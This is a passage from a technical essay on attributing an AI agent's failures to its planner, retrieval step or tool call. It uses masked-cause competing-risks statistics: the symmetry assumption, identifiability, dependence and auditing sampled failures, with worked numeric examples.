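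The same three conditions remove the masking probabilities. A run that failed at time x with the set {P,R} contributes this to the likelihood:

Sₚ(x) × Sᵣ(x) × Sₜ(x) × [hₚ(x) + hᵣ(x)]

A run that had not failed when observation stopped is *censored*. It contributes only the product of the three survival probabilities, because the engineers know only that it lasted until x. Towell also covers failures whose exact time is unknown. If the shop discovers a wrong refund at a weekly audit, the engineers integrate the expression over all the times when the failure could have occurred.

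Towell works through an example with six systems. Four failed, at times 1.1, 1.3, 2.6 and 3.7, with candidate sets {1,2}, {2}, {2,3} and {1,3}. The other two were still working at time 5. If the hazards are constant, their estimates are about 0.137 for component 2 and 0.0385 each for components 1 and 3. These add up to 0.214, which is four failures divided by 18.7 units of total running time. Masking affects only how the estimate divides that total among the components.

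The same holds for the shop. If its 1,000 runs contained 20,000 steps and the hazards were constant, the overall hazard would be 200/20,000, or 1% per step. The planner would contribute 0.5%, and retrieval and the tool call 0.25% each, which gives the same 50%, 25% and 25% shares as the pass/fail version. The failure times help estimate how often the agent fails, but not each component's share of the failures when the components' hazards are constant or always rise and fall in proportion.

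### When timing helps to identify the cause

The time of a failure helps identify its cause when some components tend to fail early and others late. Suppose that 70 of the planner's 100 failures happen in the first five steps, compared with 10 of retrieval's 50. If the masking probabilities stay the same throughout the run, a {P,R} failure in the first five steps has a 70/80 chance of being the planner's, or about 88%. For a later failure, the chance is 30/70, or about 43%. Averaged over all 60 such failures, the planner's share is still two thirds, but the engineers can make a better guess about each one.

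The documentation for Towell's software package *maskedhaz* shows the effect with a model fitted to 300 simulated systems, 133 of which failed before observation stopped. Component 1 wears out, while component 3 fails at a constant rate. If a diagnosis narrows the cause to these two, the fitted hazards make them about equally likely for a failure at time 25. For a failure at time 50, the probability that component 1 is the cause is 72%.

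The independence assumption matters less here than it seems to, because Craiu and Duchesne define each hazard among the systems that are still running. Hazards defined this way add up to the overall hazard even if the components influence one another. The engineers need more than these hazards to predict what would happen if they fixed the planner. Runs that no longer failed at the planner would go on to use retrieval and tool calls, and if hard requests cause trouble for every component, those runs would fail more often than average.

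### What could count as time for an agent

Researchers have used several clocks for agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) counts steps, recording the first step at which an agent claims a reward instead of waiting and treating agents that had not claimed by step 20 as censored. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, counts attempts. Tokens or tool calls would also work. If the hazards are constant on the chosen clock, the choice changes their units but does not change the shares.

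Engineers need to decide in advance whether to count a run that hits its step limit as a failure, which requires a candidate set, or treat it as censored. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke reviewed, 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failure, so a later analyst could not choose between the two treatments.

A harder problem is that an agent's mistake often comes many steps before its failure, whereas a machine that stops when a part breaks does both at the same time. When the cause is masked, the engineers may not know when the mistake happened, because it could have been in the query at step 2 or the search at step 3. They can use the step at which the failure became visible, but each component's hazard then reflects both when it makes mistakes and how long they stay hidden.

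Differences between tasks can also look like changes over time. Suppose half of the shop's requests are hard and fail at 10% per step, while the other half fail at 1% per step. The average failure rate is 5.5% at the first step, but hard requests drop out faster, so by step 11 the average among the surviving runs is about 3.5%. The hazard seems to fall as the run goes on, although it is constant for every request.

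Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. One rationale was that a longer task has more steps, and a failure at any step can end the attempt. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord instead concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on.

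Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that the usual evidence, a curve of success rates against task length with each task at a single length, cannot settle the question. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a curve that suggests falling hazards even when hazards are constant or rising. Running each task several times helps to distinguish falling hazards from a mixture of difficulties, provided that the start of a long task is no harder than the same steps in a short one. That condition did not hold in four experiments with two open models, where asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared.

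For most agent logs, the pass/fail version is therefore the safer choice. Failure times can improve the diagnosis of individual runs, but only if the team logs when errors begin and compares requests of similar length and difficulty. Otherwise, the model may attribute a late failure to retrieval because of the kind of request that tends to last that long.

### From machine parts to agents

The method was developed from field data on machines. Miyakawa (1982), in *Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Data in Competing Risks Model*, estimated component failure rates from the lifetimes of whole systems whose records were incomplete. Miyakawa's better-known 1984 paper gave exact formulas for two components. Usher and Hodgson (1988), in *Maximum likelihood analysis of component reliability using masked system life-test data*, extended the method to three components with constant failure rates and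 called a cause "masked" if it was unknown because of cost or limited diagnosis. They solved the equations by repeated approximation but did not prove that the procedure would always reach an answer, so Lin and colleagues looked for an exact solution five years later.

Much of this work was done because companies wanted to learn about parts from products already in use, and exact diagnosis was expensive. *Bayesian Inference for Masked System Lifetime Data* (Reiser, Guttman and colleagues) analysed failures of an IBM PS/2 computer. *Reliability of components of coherent systems* (Rodrigues, Pereira and Polpo, 2017) used records of 172 hard drives, 38% of which had no identified cause of failure. When a drive failed, technicians replaced every suspected part to get it working again quickly, so they never learned which part was at fault.

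Medical researchers faced the same problem with causes of death. *Model Selection for the Competing-Risks Model With and Without Masking* (Craiu and Lee, 2005) mentions a study of motorcycle deaths in which 40% of the death certificates lacked information. An autopsy can settle such cases but is too costly to perform on everyone. Flehinger and colleagues developed a method that uses a similar second examination on a small sample of masked cases. They applied it first to pass/fail data and later, in *Survival with competing risks and masked causes of failures*, to failure times.

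Towell's recent work mainly organises these earlier results. It began with a master's project, *Reliability Estimation in Series Systems* (2023), and led to the general framework of February 2026, in which Towell does not claim to have invented the three conditions or the basic likelihood. Two free R packages followed. *maskedcauses* (2026) handles constant hazards and a common family of rising or falling ones, and *maskedhaz* accepts any hazard function. An engineer with only pass/fail data can use the constant-hazard model in *maskedcauses* by entering the same time for every failure, because the times then do not affect the shares.

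No published study appears to have fitted this likelihood to AI agent failures. Bouke notes that survival analysis of agent runs has so far covered only one type of event at a time. Bouke's own model distinguishes how a run ends, such as in success or a safe stop, but not which component was at fault.

*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most closely related work. It models a self-driving car's processing chain, in which sensors feed software that detects objects and then locates them. When the detector makes a mistake, the records don't show whether the detector was at fault or had received a bad image. The researchers treated the origin as unknown and estimated it with a form of EM, using a driving simulator in which they could inject errors into chosen modules. Similarly,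 the shop can't tell whether a wrong page came from retrieval or from the planner's query. But the researchers' data record errors at every stage over time, while the shop has one candidate set for each failed run.

*SETA* (2026) avoids masking by testing each component of an AI system against its own specification and measuring how often the component violates it when the whole system fails. A team that can write such checks for its planner and retrieval step has less need to estimate failure shares from candidate sets. The masked-cause likelihood is a reasonable tool for a team with thousands of failures and sparse logs, but its successes have been with hard drives and computers, where engineers had better grounds than they do with agents for assuming that faults in different parts are equally hard to identify.

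## The symmetry assumption and when it fails

The shop's estimate of 50% for the planner and 25% each for retrieval and the tool call depends on the symmetry assumption, which requires a planner fault and a retrieval fault to be equally likely to leave the candidate set {P,R} in the log. The shop's counts don't support this assumption, and several ordinary features of agent logs would violate it.

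### What the assumption says

In symbols, symmetry for {P,R} means

m(PR|P) = m(PR|R)

and a larger set needs the same equality across all its members. Bayes' rule separates this from how often each component is at fault. For a failure logged as {P,R}, the odds that the planner caused it rather than retrieval are

(p / r) × (m(PR|P) / m(PR|R))

The first fraction compares how often the two components cause failures, and the second compares how often the logs narrow their faults down to {P,R}. Under the symmetry assumption, the second fraction is 1, so the odds stay at the shop's two to one against the planner.

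Symmetry requires a candidate set to be equally probable whichever of its members failed. This can easily be confused with the claim that all the suspects are equally likely. Towell's December 2025 draft, *Relaxed Candidate Set Models for Masked Data in Series Systems*, introduces the condition informally by saying that each component in the set is "equally likely to have failed", but its formal definition states the condition correctly and its formulas follow that definition. An engineer who followed the informal version would split every masked failure equally and get shares of 42%, 32% and 27%. Those shares violate symmetry because they imply that 36% of the planner's failures appear as {P,R}, compared with 47% of retrieval's.

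### The Monty Hall problem

The symmetry assumption is a case of what statisticians call *coarsening at random*, a condition Heitjan and Rubin (1991) introduced in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*. Data are coarse when an observer learns only a set that contains the true value, such as the decade in which someone was born. They are coarsened at random if every value in the set would have produced that set with the same probability. For a failed run, the true value is the component at fault and the observed set is the candidate set.

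The Monty Hall problem is a simple case where the symmetry assumption fails. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers a switch to door 2. The candidates are now {1,2}. Assuming they are still equally likely because they started out that way wrongly implies that switching makes no difference.

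But if the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, because he never opens the contestant's door or reveals the car. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3. If he picks between them at random, the set {1,2} is twice as likely when the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1, so switching wins two times out of three.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2003), trace the mistake to treating "the host showed me {1,2}" as if it meant only "the car is behind door 1 or door 2". The two are interchangeable exactly when coarsening at random holds. An engineer who reads {P,R} in a log can make the same mistake, because how that set got there may be evidence about the cause.

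### When symmetry can hold

Symmetry is guaranteed only when the possible sets never overlap, as Grünwald and Halpern prove. Suppose the shop's log showed only whether the tool call was at fault, so that every failure appeared as {P,R} or {T}. Planner faults and retrieval faults would both always appear as {P,R}, and symmetry would hold automatically. But such a log would show only the combined share of failures from the planner and retrieval.

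Symmetry can fail when the sets overlap, and in some logs it must. Suppose the engineers have time to clear only one component per failure, either the tool call, leaving {P,R}, or the planner, leaving {R,T}. Planner faults then always appear as {P,R}, so symmetry requires retrieval faults to always appear as {P,R} too. But tool-call faults always appear as {R,T}, so symmetry also requires retrieval faults to always appear as {R,T}. These requirements contradict each other, so symmetry can't hold if all three components sometimes fail. This is the Monty Hall problem, with retrieval as the contestant's door.

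If the log can contain all three pairs, {P,R}, {R,T} and {P,T}, symmetry requires each component's faults to split evenly between its two sets. Call the masking probabilities of the three sets a, b and c, in that order. Planner faults must appear in one of the planner's two sets, so a + c = 1. Likewise, a + b = 1 for retrieval and b + c = 1 for the tool call, and the only solution is one half for each. The split must therefore behave like a fair coin toss. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, point out that a biased coin can destroy the symmetry.

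A more natural way to get symmetry is to decide how closely to examine a failure before knowing anything about its cause. Grünwald and Halpern describe this as choosing a sensor at random. Each sensor sorts the possible causes into groups that don't overlap and reports the group containing the true cause. Symmetry then holds for the whole log, even though groups from different sensors may overlap.

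*Random partition masking model for censored and masked competing risks data* (Yu, Wong and colleagues, 2010) applies the same idea to repairs. A technician might follow the plan "check part 1, then part 2, then stop to save money". If the choice of plan does not depend on which part failed, the candidate sets satisfy the symmetry assumption. The paper presents this as the first practical justification for the assumption.

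The shop's estimate fits such a process exactly. Suppose the shop had picked a logging level at random for each run, recording nothing for 20% of the failures, only the tool results for 40%, and everything for the other 40%. With true shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, the expected counts would match its table.

In the shop's case, however, whether engineers could name the exact cause depended on the kind of fault. Symmetry would then hold only if missing steps happened to make up the same fraction of the planner's faults as empty searches do of retrieval's.

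Other symmetric processes exist, but Gill and Grünwald show that they can be contrived. Such a process picks at random from a list of sets in which every component appears equally often. With three pairs, each component appears twice. With nine components, some symmetric processes need a list in which each appears 34 times, and the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of components. They conclude that symmetric processes will very rarely arise in practice unless they amount to choosing a sensor at random.

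Engineers can check whether symmetry is plausible by looking at how they decided the depth of each investigation. It is plausible if they fixed the depth in advance, but not if they investigated further whenever a query looked odd.

### What the counts can reveal

We cannot tell from the counts of candidate sets whether the symmetry assumption holds. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that when there are finitely many possible causes, any frequencies of candidate sets could have come from a symmetric process. Grünwald and Halpern discuss this theorem.

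A symmetric explanation can still be unbelievable. Suppose a log contains only pairs, with 70% of failures in {P,R}, 20% in {R,T} and 10% in {P,T}. If all three components sometimes fail, symmetry forces the even split described above, so {P,R} can't exceed half of all failures. The theorem still holds because symmetry fits the counts perfectly if the tool call never causes a failure, the planner causes a third of them and retrieval causes two thirds. An engineer who has seen even one tool call cause a failure would reject that explanation, but would be using knowledge from outside the counts.

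Richer data sometimes make the assumption testable. Cator (2004), in *On the Testability of the CAR Assumption*, considers patients who each see a doctor once. The doctor records the date and whether a certain disease has begun. Coarsening at random here means the timing of the visit is unrelated to when the disease starts. Some patients come in the first half of the study and are already ill, and others come in the second half and are still healthy. Under coarsening at random, the product of these two groups' shares of all patients can't exceed 1/16, or 6.25%. If each group made up 40% of patients, the product would be 16% and the assumption would be wrong.

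Passing the test would prove little, because other processes can produce the same data. Cator concludes that data can sometimes rule out the assumption but never verify it. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability for categorical data*, finds that the data can contradict coarsening at random once the analyst assumes a particular formula for the underlying probabilities. The shop has no such formula for its failure shares, so it can't test the assumption this way.

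### How agent logs break symmetry

We have reasons to doubt symmetry in agent logs because of how people and software produce the logs. These reasons indicate the probable direction of the error, but not its size.

A broken tool call often returns an error code, while a search that ranks the wrong page first returns a page that looks normal. Retrieval faults should therefore be masked more often than tool-call faults. Suppose the logs were twice as likely to narrow the cause to {P,R,T} after a planner or retrieval fault as after a tool-call fault, with symmetry still holding for {P,R}. The tool call's share would fall only from 25% to about 22.5%, because the logs leave it as one of several possible causes in few of the shop's failures.

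The direction is harder to predict between the planner and retrieval. A missing plan step is easier to notice than a badly ranked page, but an empty search result is easier to notice than a slightly vague query.

When logs keep each component's output but not its input, faults in earlier components are easier to identify. If the plan omits a step, the plan itself shows the omission. To blame retrieval for a wrong page, an engineer must also show that retrieval received a sound query, and the log may not contain the query. The engineer can therefore often trace a planner fault to the planner alone, {P}, but can only narrow a retrieval fault to the planner or retrieval, {P,R}.

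Investigators also suspect some components by default. Towell's draft mentions experienced technicians who tend to list the parts that seem likely to have failed, and it includes a simple model that can describe such habits. In the model, the list always includes the component at fault, and investigators add each innocent component independently, with its own fixed probability.

Suppose the shop's engineers list components that are not at fault at different rates: 60% for the planner, 30% for the retrieval step and 20% for the tool call. If retrieval is at fault, they write {P,R} with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, by adding the planner and leaving out the tool call. If the planner is at fault, they write {P,R} with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, by adding retrieval and leaving out the tool call. A {P,R} set is twice as likely under a retrieval fault as under a planner fault. The rate for the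 tool call doesn't affect this ratio because both products include the same 0.8.

This result holds even though the engineers suspect the planner more, because they put the planner on most lists anyway and seldom list retrieval without a reason. The planner's presence on a list is therefore only weak evidence that it caused the failure, and retrieval's presence is stronger evidence. A likelihood that assumes symmetry leaves out this difference, so it overestimates the probability that the component they list most often is at fault.

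The shop's log can't have come from exactly this process, because the process would also have produced some {P,T} and {R,T} sets and broken the symmetry of {P,R,T}. Still, a moderate habit of suspicion is enough to produce a factor of two.

### How far the shop's answer moves

Suppose the 40 failures with the set {P,R,T} came from random logging outages that left the engineers no evidence for narrowing down the cause. The symmetry assumption is then reasonable for that set and in doubt only for {P,R}.

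The 40 {P,R,T} failures are 20% of the total, so 20% of each component's failures appear as {P,R,T}. The tool call's 40 exact diagnoses are the other 80% of its failures, so it caused 50 failures, or 25% of the total. The planner and retrieval caused the remaining 150. The planner's 40 exact diagnoses can be at most 80% of its failures, so it caused at least 50. By the same reasoning, retrieval caused at least 25, which leaves at most 125 for the planner. The planner's share can therefore be anywhere from 25% to 62.5%, and retrieval's share falls from 50% to 12.5% as the planner's rises.

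If the engineers know how far the masking departs from symmetry, they can add a weight to the likelihood to account for it. When {P,R} is twice as likely after a retrieval fault as after a planner fault, the factor (p + r)⁶⁰ becomes (p + 2r)⁶⁰. The best-fitting shares are then 37.5% for the planner, 37.5% for retrieval and 25% for the tool call. The table gives the results for other weights.

| When {P,R} appears in the log | Planner | Retrieval | Tool call | Chance that the planner caused a {P,R} failure |
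|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after planner faults | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 100% |
| Twice as likely after a planner fault | 57.6% | 17.4% | 25% | 87% |
| Equally likely after either (symmetry) | 50% | 25% | 25% | 67% |
| Twice as likely after a retrieval fault | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 33% |
| Three times as likely after a retrieval fault | 32.7% | 42.3% | 25% | 20% |
| Only after retrieval faults | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

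Every row fits the five counts perfectly, so collecting more failures of the same kind would not help choose between them. With 2,000 failures instead of 200, the planner's margin of sampling error would shrink from about 10 percentage points to about 3, but the 12.5-point gap between symmetry and a factor of two would not change.

Testing several assumptions this way is called *sensitivity analysis*. Here it shows that, sampling error aside, the planner causes more failures than retrieval unless a retrieval fault is more than twice as likely as a planner fault to appear as {P,R}. Engineers who can rule that out can repair the planner first without knowing the exact ratio. Attributing individual failures requires more care, because the chance that the planner caused a given {P,R} failure drops from 67% under the symmetry assumption to 33% if a retrieval fault is twice as likely to appear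 that way.

Engineers who know the factor only roughly can put a probability distribution on it. Grünwald and Halpern cite Robins, Rotnitzky and Scharfstein, who do this for departures from coarsening at random in general.

If the engineers drop symmetry for {P,R,T} as well, they can assume only that each set contains the true cause. The planner then caused at least the 40 failures traced to it alone and at most those plus all 100 masked failures, or 20% to 70% of the total. Retrieval's range is 10% to 60%, and the tool call's is 20% to 40%. Yu and colleagues derive the same kind of range for a system with two components, where every value in the range fits the data equally well.

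Real machine data can be just as ambiguous. Yu and colleagues reprint the records of the IBM PS/2 computers, in which 8 of 682 machines failed. Two failures are traced to component 1, two to component 2 and one to component 3, while the other three are masked. If the analyst ignores the failure times, the symmetry assumption attributes about 37% of the failures to each of components 1 and 2, and about 26% to component 3. Without symmetry, components 1 and 2 could each have caused 25% to 50% of the eight failures, and component 3 could have caused 12.5% to 50%.

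### Whether to assume symmetry anyway

Reliability researchers began to question the assumption soon after they adopted it. Lin and colleagues used it for their exact formula in 1993, but referred readers to a companion study by Lin and Guess of two-component systems in which masking depends on the cause. *Dependent masking and system life data analysis* (Guttman, Lin and colleagues, 1995) then presented a Bayesian method for such systems, assuming constant failure rates. *Bayesian analysis of pareto reliability with dependent masked data* (Xu and Tang) later did the same for components whose lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution.

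Yu and colleagues cite Lin and Guess, and Guttman and colleagues, for the argument that the symmetry assumption is misleading. They also quote Mukhopadhyay and Basu, who write that the assumption "is done purely for mathematical convenience without practical justification". The random inspection plans of Yu and colleagues provide a practical justification, but only when investigators choose a plan without regard to the cause.

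Towell's draft defends symmetry as a default when nobody knows how the masking works or when the sample is small. This has some merit, because any other assumption requires choosing a weight, and an engineer who guesses wrong could end up further from the truth than one who assumes symmetry. In a small sample, random variation may also outweigh the bias. The draft also suggests that the bias might affect all components similarly and leave their ranking unchanged. The shop's table is a counterexample, since a factor of three puts retrieval ahead of the planner.

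The draft supports its defence with a simulation of three components with true failure rates of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The simulated investigators were more likely to list an innocent component if it would have failed soon afterwards. Wrongly assuming symmetry increased the typical error by at most 9% compared with a model meant to describe the masking correctly.

This is weak evidence, because the supposedly correct model seems to be faulty. In the runs where symmetry held, it underestimated the first component's rate by 0.129, while the model that assumed symmetry was off by only 0.001. In the runs that departed furthest from symmetry, the symmetric model underestimated the first component's rate by 15% and overestimated the third's by 9%. Even in those runs, the true rates imply that no set was more than about 1.4 times as likely when one member was the cause as when another was, so the simulation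 never tested a factor of two.

For a single failure, an investigator can also choose the answer that does best in the worst case. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) treats the problem as a game against an opponent who knows the true cause and picks the candidate set to make prediction as hard as possible. Suppose a log can show only {P,R} or {R,T}, and the three components are known to fail equally often. This is again the Monty Hall problem, and the worst-case answer gives retrieval a probability of 1/3 and the other component 2/3, whichever set appears. This answer guards against two extremes, in which retrieval faults always appear as {P,R} or always appear as {R,T}.

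van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that such opponents are rare in practice. The advantage of their answer is that it limits the expected error however the masking works. But it takes the failure shares as given, so the shop would need to know them already.

A cautious engineer would therefore report the symmetric estimate with the range around it, and say which departures from symmetry seem plausible. Narrowing the range requires learning how the masking works. According to Gill and Grünwald, analysts who don't believe in coarsening at random have little choice but to model and estimate the process that produced the sets. The shop's five counts are not enough for that, so its engineers would need some failures whose true cause they know, because they investigated further or injected the faults themselves.

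## Which shares the data can determine, and what checking a sample adds

Even if the symmetry assumption holds, the candidate sets may not determine the failure shares. The shares are *identifiable* if different shares would always produce different long-run frequencies of candidate sets. If two possible answers would produce the same frequencies, collecting more failures of the same kind can't show which is right. Engineers can check whether the shares are identifiable before estimating them, because this depends mainly on which candidate sets the log can contain.

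### Components that always appear together

If the shop could never tell a planner fault from a retrieval fault, it could estimate only their combined share from its log. The 120 failures now divided among {P}, {R} and {P,R} would all appear as {P,R}, and the likelihood would depend on the shares only through (p + r)¹²⁰ × t⁴⁰.

This expression is largest when p + r is 75%. It has the same value whether the planner causes 70% of failures and retrieval 5%, or the other way round. *Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems* calls such components "diagnostically confounded".

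Software may still print a single answer. EM would give the planner and retrieval 37.5% each if it started from equal shares, but 50% and 25% if it started with the planner's share twice retrieval's. Craiu and Duchesne recommend running the algorithm from several starting points, because different results show that the data don't determine the answer.

Towell's framework offers three remedies. Engineers can merge the confounded components and report only their combined share. They can assume that the components fail equally often, which makes sense for identical capacitors on a circuit board but not for a planner and a search engine. Or they can add a Bayesian prior, a statement of which shares they considered plausible before seeing the data. The split between the two components will still come from the prior, however many {P,R} failures they collect.

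Towell showed in the 2025 draft that asymmetric masking can help engineers determine the shares if they know its size. Suppose they know that the tool call caused 50 of the 200 failures, and that the logs narrow 80% of planner faults but only 40% of retrieval faults to {P,R}, leaving the rest at {P,R,T}. If 100 of the other 150 failures have the set {P,R}, the planner must have caused 100 and retrieval 50, because 0.8 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 100. If both percentages were the same, every split of the 150 failures between planner and retrieval would predict the same number of {P,R} sets.

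### Why separating every pair is not enough

Towell's draft gives a test for identifiability under the three standard conditions. For every pair of components, at least one candidate set in the log must contain one of them without the other. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for identifiability.

In this example, an agent has four components, numbered 1 to 4. For each failure, the engineers toss a coin to choose between two diagnostic tests. One narrows the cause to {1,2} or {3,4}, and the other to {2,3} or {4,1}. Symmetry holds because the coin toss doesn't depend on the cause. The sets also separate every pair of components. For example, {2,3} separates 1 from 2, and {1,2} separates 1 from 3. Yet all three rows of this table predict the same log.

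| Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 | Frequency of each of the four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 25% |

In every row, the two components in each set have a combined share of 50%, and half the time the engineers run the test that can report that set. Raising the shares of components 1 and 3 by any amount and lowering those of 2 and 4 by the same amount leaves all four combined shares unchanged. The data are therefore consistent with any share from 0 to 50% for component 1.

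The correct test uses a table with a row for each candidate set and a column for each component. Each entry is 1 if the component is in the set and 0 otherwise.

| Candidate set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {3,4} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {4,1} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table must have *full column rank*, meaning that no column can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the others. This table does not, because the sum of columns 1 and 3 equals the sum of columns 2 and 4. If the data are pass/fail and every component causes some failures, the shares are identifiable under the three conditions exactly when the table has full column rank.

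A log must therefore contain at least as many different sets as there are components, though the example shows that this isn't always enough. Adding occasional exact diagnoses of component 1 would make it possible to determine every share in the example. The diagnoses would give the share of component 1, {1,2} would then give the share of component 2, and the other two would follow.

With three components, the pairs {P,R}, {R,T} and {P,T} alone are enough to determine every share, since adding p + r to p + t and subtracting r + t leaves twice the planner's share. The shop's log also determines every share, because it contains exact diagnoses of all three components.

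Passing the test doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. If the shop had traced only four failures to the planner and two to retrieval, the shares would still be identifiable, but the 95% confidence interval for the planner's part of the two components' combined share would run from about 22% to 96%.

*Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems*, published two months after the draft, partly corrects the earlier criterion. It notes that full column rank is stricter than separating every pair, and that components with constant hazards require full column rank. Its main theorem still uses the weaker condition that every pair is separated, but adds a condition on how the components' hazards change over time.

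### What failure times add

Failure times can sometimes separate components that candidate sets can't. Suppose planner and retrieval faults always appear as {P,R}, and their combined hazard at step x is 0.4% + 0.02% × x. If the engineers assume that the planner's hazard is constant and that retrieval's starts at zero and grows in proportion to the step number, the only split that fits is 0.4% at every step for the planner and 0.02% × x for retrieval.

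The log fits other splits equally well. The planner's hazard could be a constant 0.2%, and retrieval's could start at 0.2% and rise. The engineers ruled this out by assuming that retrieval's hazard starts at zero, but nothing in the log supports that assumption. According to Towell's framework, an assumed formula can separate the hazards "even when the data cannot".

Towell's theorem also requires the hazards to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. This works for some formulas. For example, if each of the four components' hazards is proportional to a different power of time, no other hazards of that form give the same sums.

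It fails for more flexible formulas. If each hazard can be any cubic curve, the engineers can raise the curves for components 1 and 3 by a small constant and lower the other two by the same amount. All four curves are still cubic, and every sum is unchanged at every moment. The theorem therefore needs a stronger condition that restricts which hazards the analyst is willing to consider.

Craiu and Duchesne (2004), in *Using EM and Data Augmentation for the Competing Risks Model*, divide time into intervals and assume that each hazard is constant within an interval. They warn that when investigators have found the exact cause of few or no masked failures, the estimated masking probabilities depend on these hazards, and badly chosen intervals can put the estimates far from the truth. The method also requires that, for each cause, every interval include at least one failure that could have come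 from it. This usually forces the analyst to use wide intervals, where the assumption of a constant hazard is more likely to be wrong.

### When hard requests trouble every component

Hard requests may make every component more likely to fail, which would break the independence that failure-time formulas usually assume. A log that records only the first failure in each run can't show whether this is happening.

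Tsiatis (1975) proved this for animals exposed to several causes of death in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. In the model, each cause has a potential time of death, when it would have killed the animal if no other cause had been present. An experimenter observes only the earliest of these times and its cause. Tsiatis showed that for any such record, even a perfectly accurate one, some model with independent causes fits exactly, so a good fit is not evidence that the causes are independent.

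Wrongly assuming independence matters when someone predicts what would happen if one cause were removed. In one of Tsiatis's examples, an animal exposed only to the first cause has a 61% chance of surviving to age 5. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 47% if the dependence was weak and 17% if it was stronger. Here, animals that resist one cause are more vulnerable to the other, so the analyst is too pessimistic. Hard requests create the opposite pattern and make the analyst too optimistic.

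The shop wants to know how many failures it would prevent by repairing the planner completely. The three rows of the next table describe different mixes of requests that could each produce the shop's log, with 200 failures in 1,000 runs and shares of 50%, 25% and 25%.

| Mix of requests | Failures after the repair | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 are equally hard | 106 | 94 |
| 250 are hard and the other 750 never fail | 138 | 62 |
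| 200 are so hard that every component would fail | 200 | 0 |

In the first row, each run has an 80% chance of success. The planner accounts for half the total hazard, so removing its share raises that chance to the square root of 0.8, or about 89%. In the second row, the same change raises the chance of success on hard requests from 20% to about 45%, so 138 of the 250 still fail. In the third, the planner was only the first component to fail in 100 of the runs, and another component fails in those runs if the planner is repaired.

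Without an assumption about dependence, the shop can say only that between 100 and 200 failures would remain. The 100 that retrieval and the tool call caused would still happen, and some or all of the 100 that the planner caused might still happen for another reason.

Recording how requests differ can narrow this range. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds for two common families of models once characteristics of each case are measured. Intuitively, requests on which the planner almost never fails show how the other components behave without planner failures. This depends on choosing the right model, so trying the repaired planner on a sample of requests would be better evidence.

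The failure shares don't require the causes to be independent, because they describe which component caused each actual failure, not what would have happened otherwise. *Inference for the dependent competing risks model with masked causes of failure* (Craiu and Reiser, 2006) uses this fact to extend the EM method to dependent causes, and estimates the probability that each cause has produced a failure by a given time.

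Step limits add another kind of dependence. If hard requests take more steps, they are more likely to reach the limit before a failure becomes visible, so the runs that the limit cuts short aren't a random selection. *Nonparametric modeling of multiple decrements subject to dependent censoring and masking* develops estimators that allow failure times to depend on when observation stops.

### Checking some of the masked failures

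Follow-up diagnosis replaces the symmetry assumption with evidence. Investigators choose some of the masked failures and examine them until they find the exact cause. For an agent, this might mean restoring the run at an intermediate step and changing the query.

Flehinger and colleagues give a simple calculation for pass/fail data. For each candidate set, the investigators find the fraction of checked failures that each component caused. They apply these fractions to all the failures with that set, then add the failures with exact diagnoses. The result is the maximum likelihood estimate, and the calculation does not require symmetry.

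Failure times need more elaborate models. Flehinger and colleagues (1998) assumed that the components' hazards always rise and fall in proportion. *Parametric Modeling for Survival with Competing Risks and Masked Failure Causes* (2002), by the same team, instead assumed a particular formula for each hazard. Craiu and Duchesne's version of EM, which also estimates the masking probabilities, relaxed both assumptions by letting each hazard change between time intervals while staying constant within each one.

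They tested the method on simulated data sets of 1,000 failures each, with investigators checking 30% of the masked cases. In half of the settings, some candidate sets were up to twice as likely after one cause as after another. Its symmetry test detected this asymmetry in all 100 data sets for every such setting. When symmetry held, the test wrongly rejected it in 2 to 10 of 100 data sets, where 5 would be expected. For a masking probability of 20%, the average estimates ranged from 19.5% to 20.1%, even when the analysts had chosen the wrong intervals for the hazards.

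Checking a run may also reveal more than one fault. *Estimating component-defect probability from masked system success/failure data* (Reiser, Flehinger and Conn, 1996) develops a two-stage method for systems in which several components may be defective at once. The simpler calculation assumes a single cause, so engineers who find two faults in a checked run, each sufficient to cause the failure, should record the combination as a separate cause.

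### An audit of 30 refunds

Suppose the shop's engineers randomly choose 30 of the 60 {P,R} failures, investigate each one fully, and find that the planner caused 10 and retrieval caused 20. Under the symmetric estimate, the planner would have caused two thirds of them.

Applying the audited fractions to all 60 failures gives 20 to the planner and 40 to retrieval. If the 40 failures with {P,R,T} again came from random logging outages, the engineers can set them aside. Of the remaining 160, the planner caused 40 + 20 = 60, retrieval caused 20 + 40 = 60, and the tool call caused 40. The shares are 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%.

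The next table divides all 200 failures in the same way, with the 40 {P,R,T} failures split in proportion to the shares.

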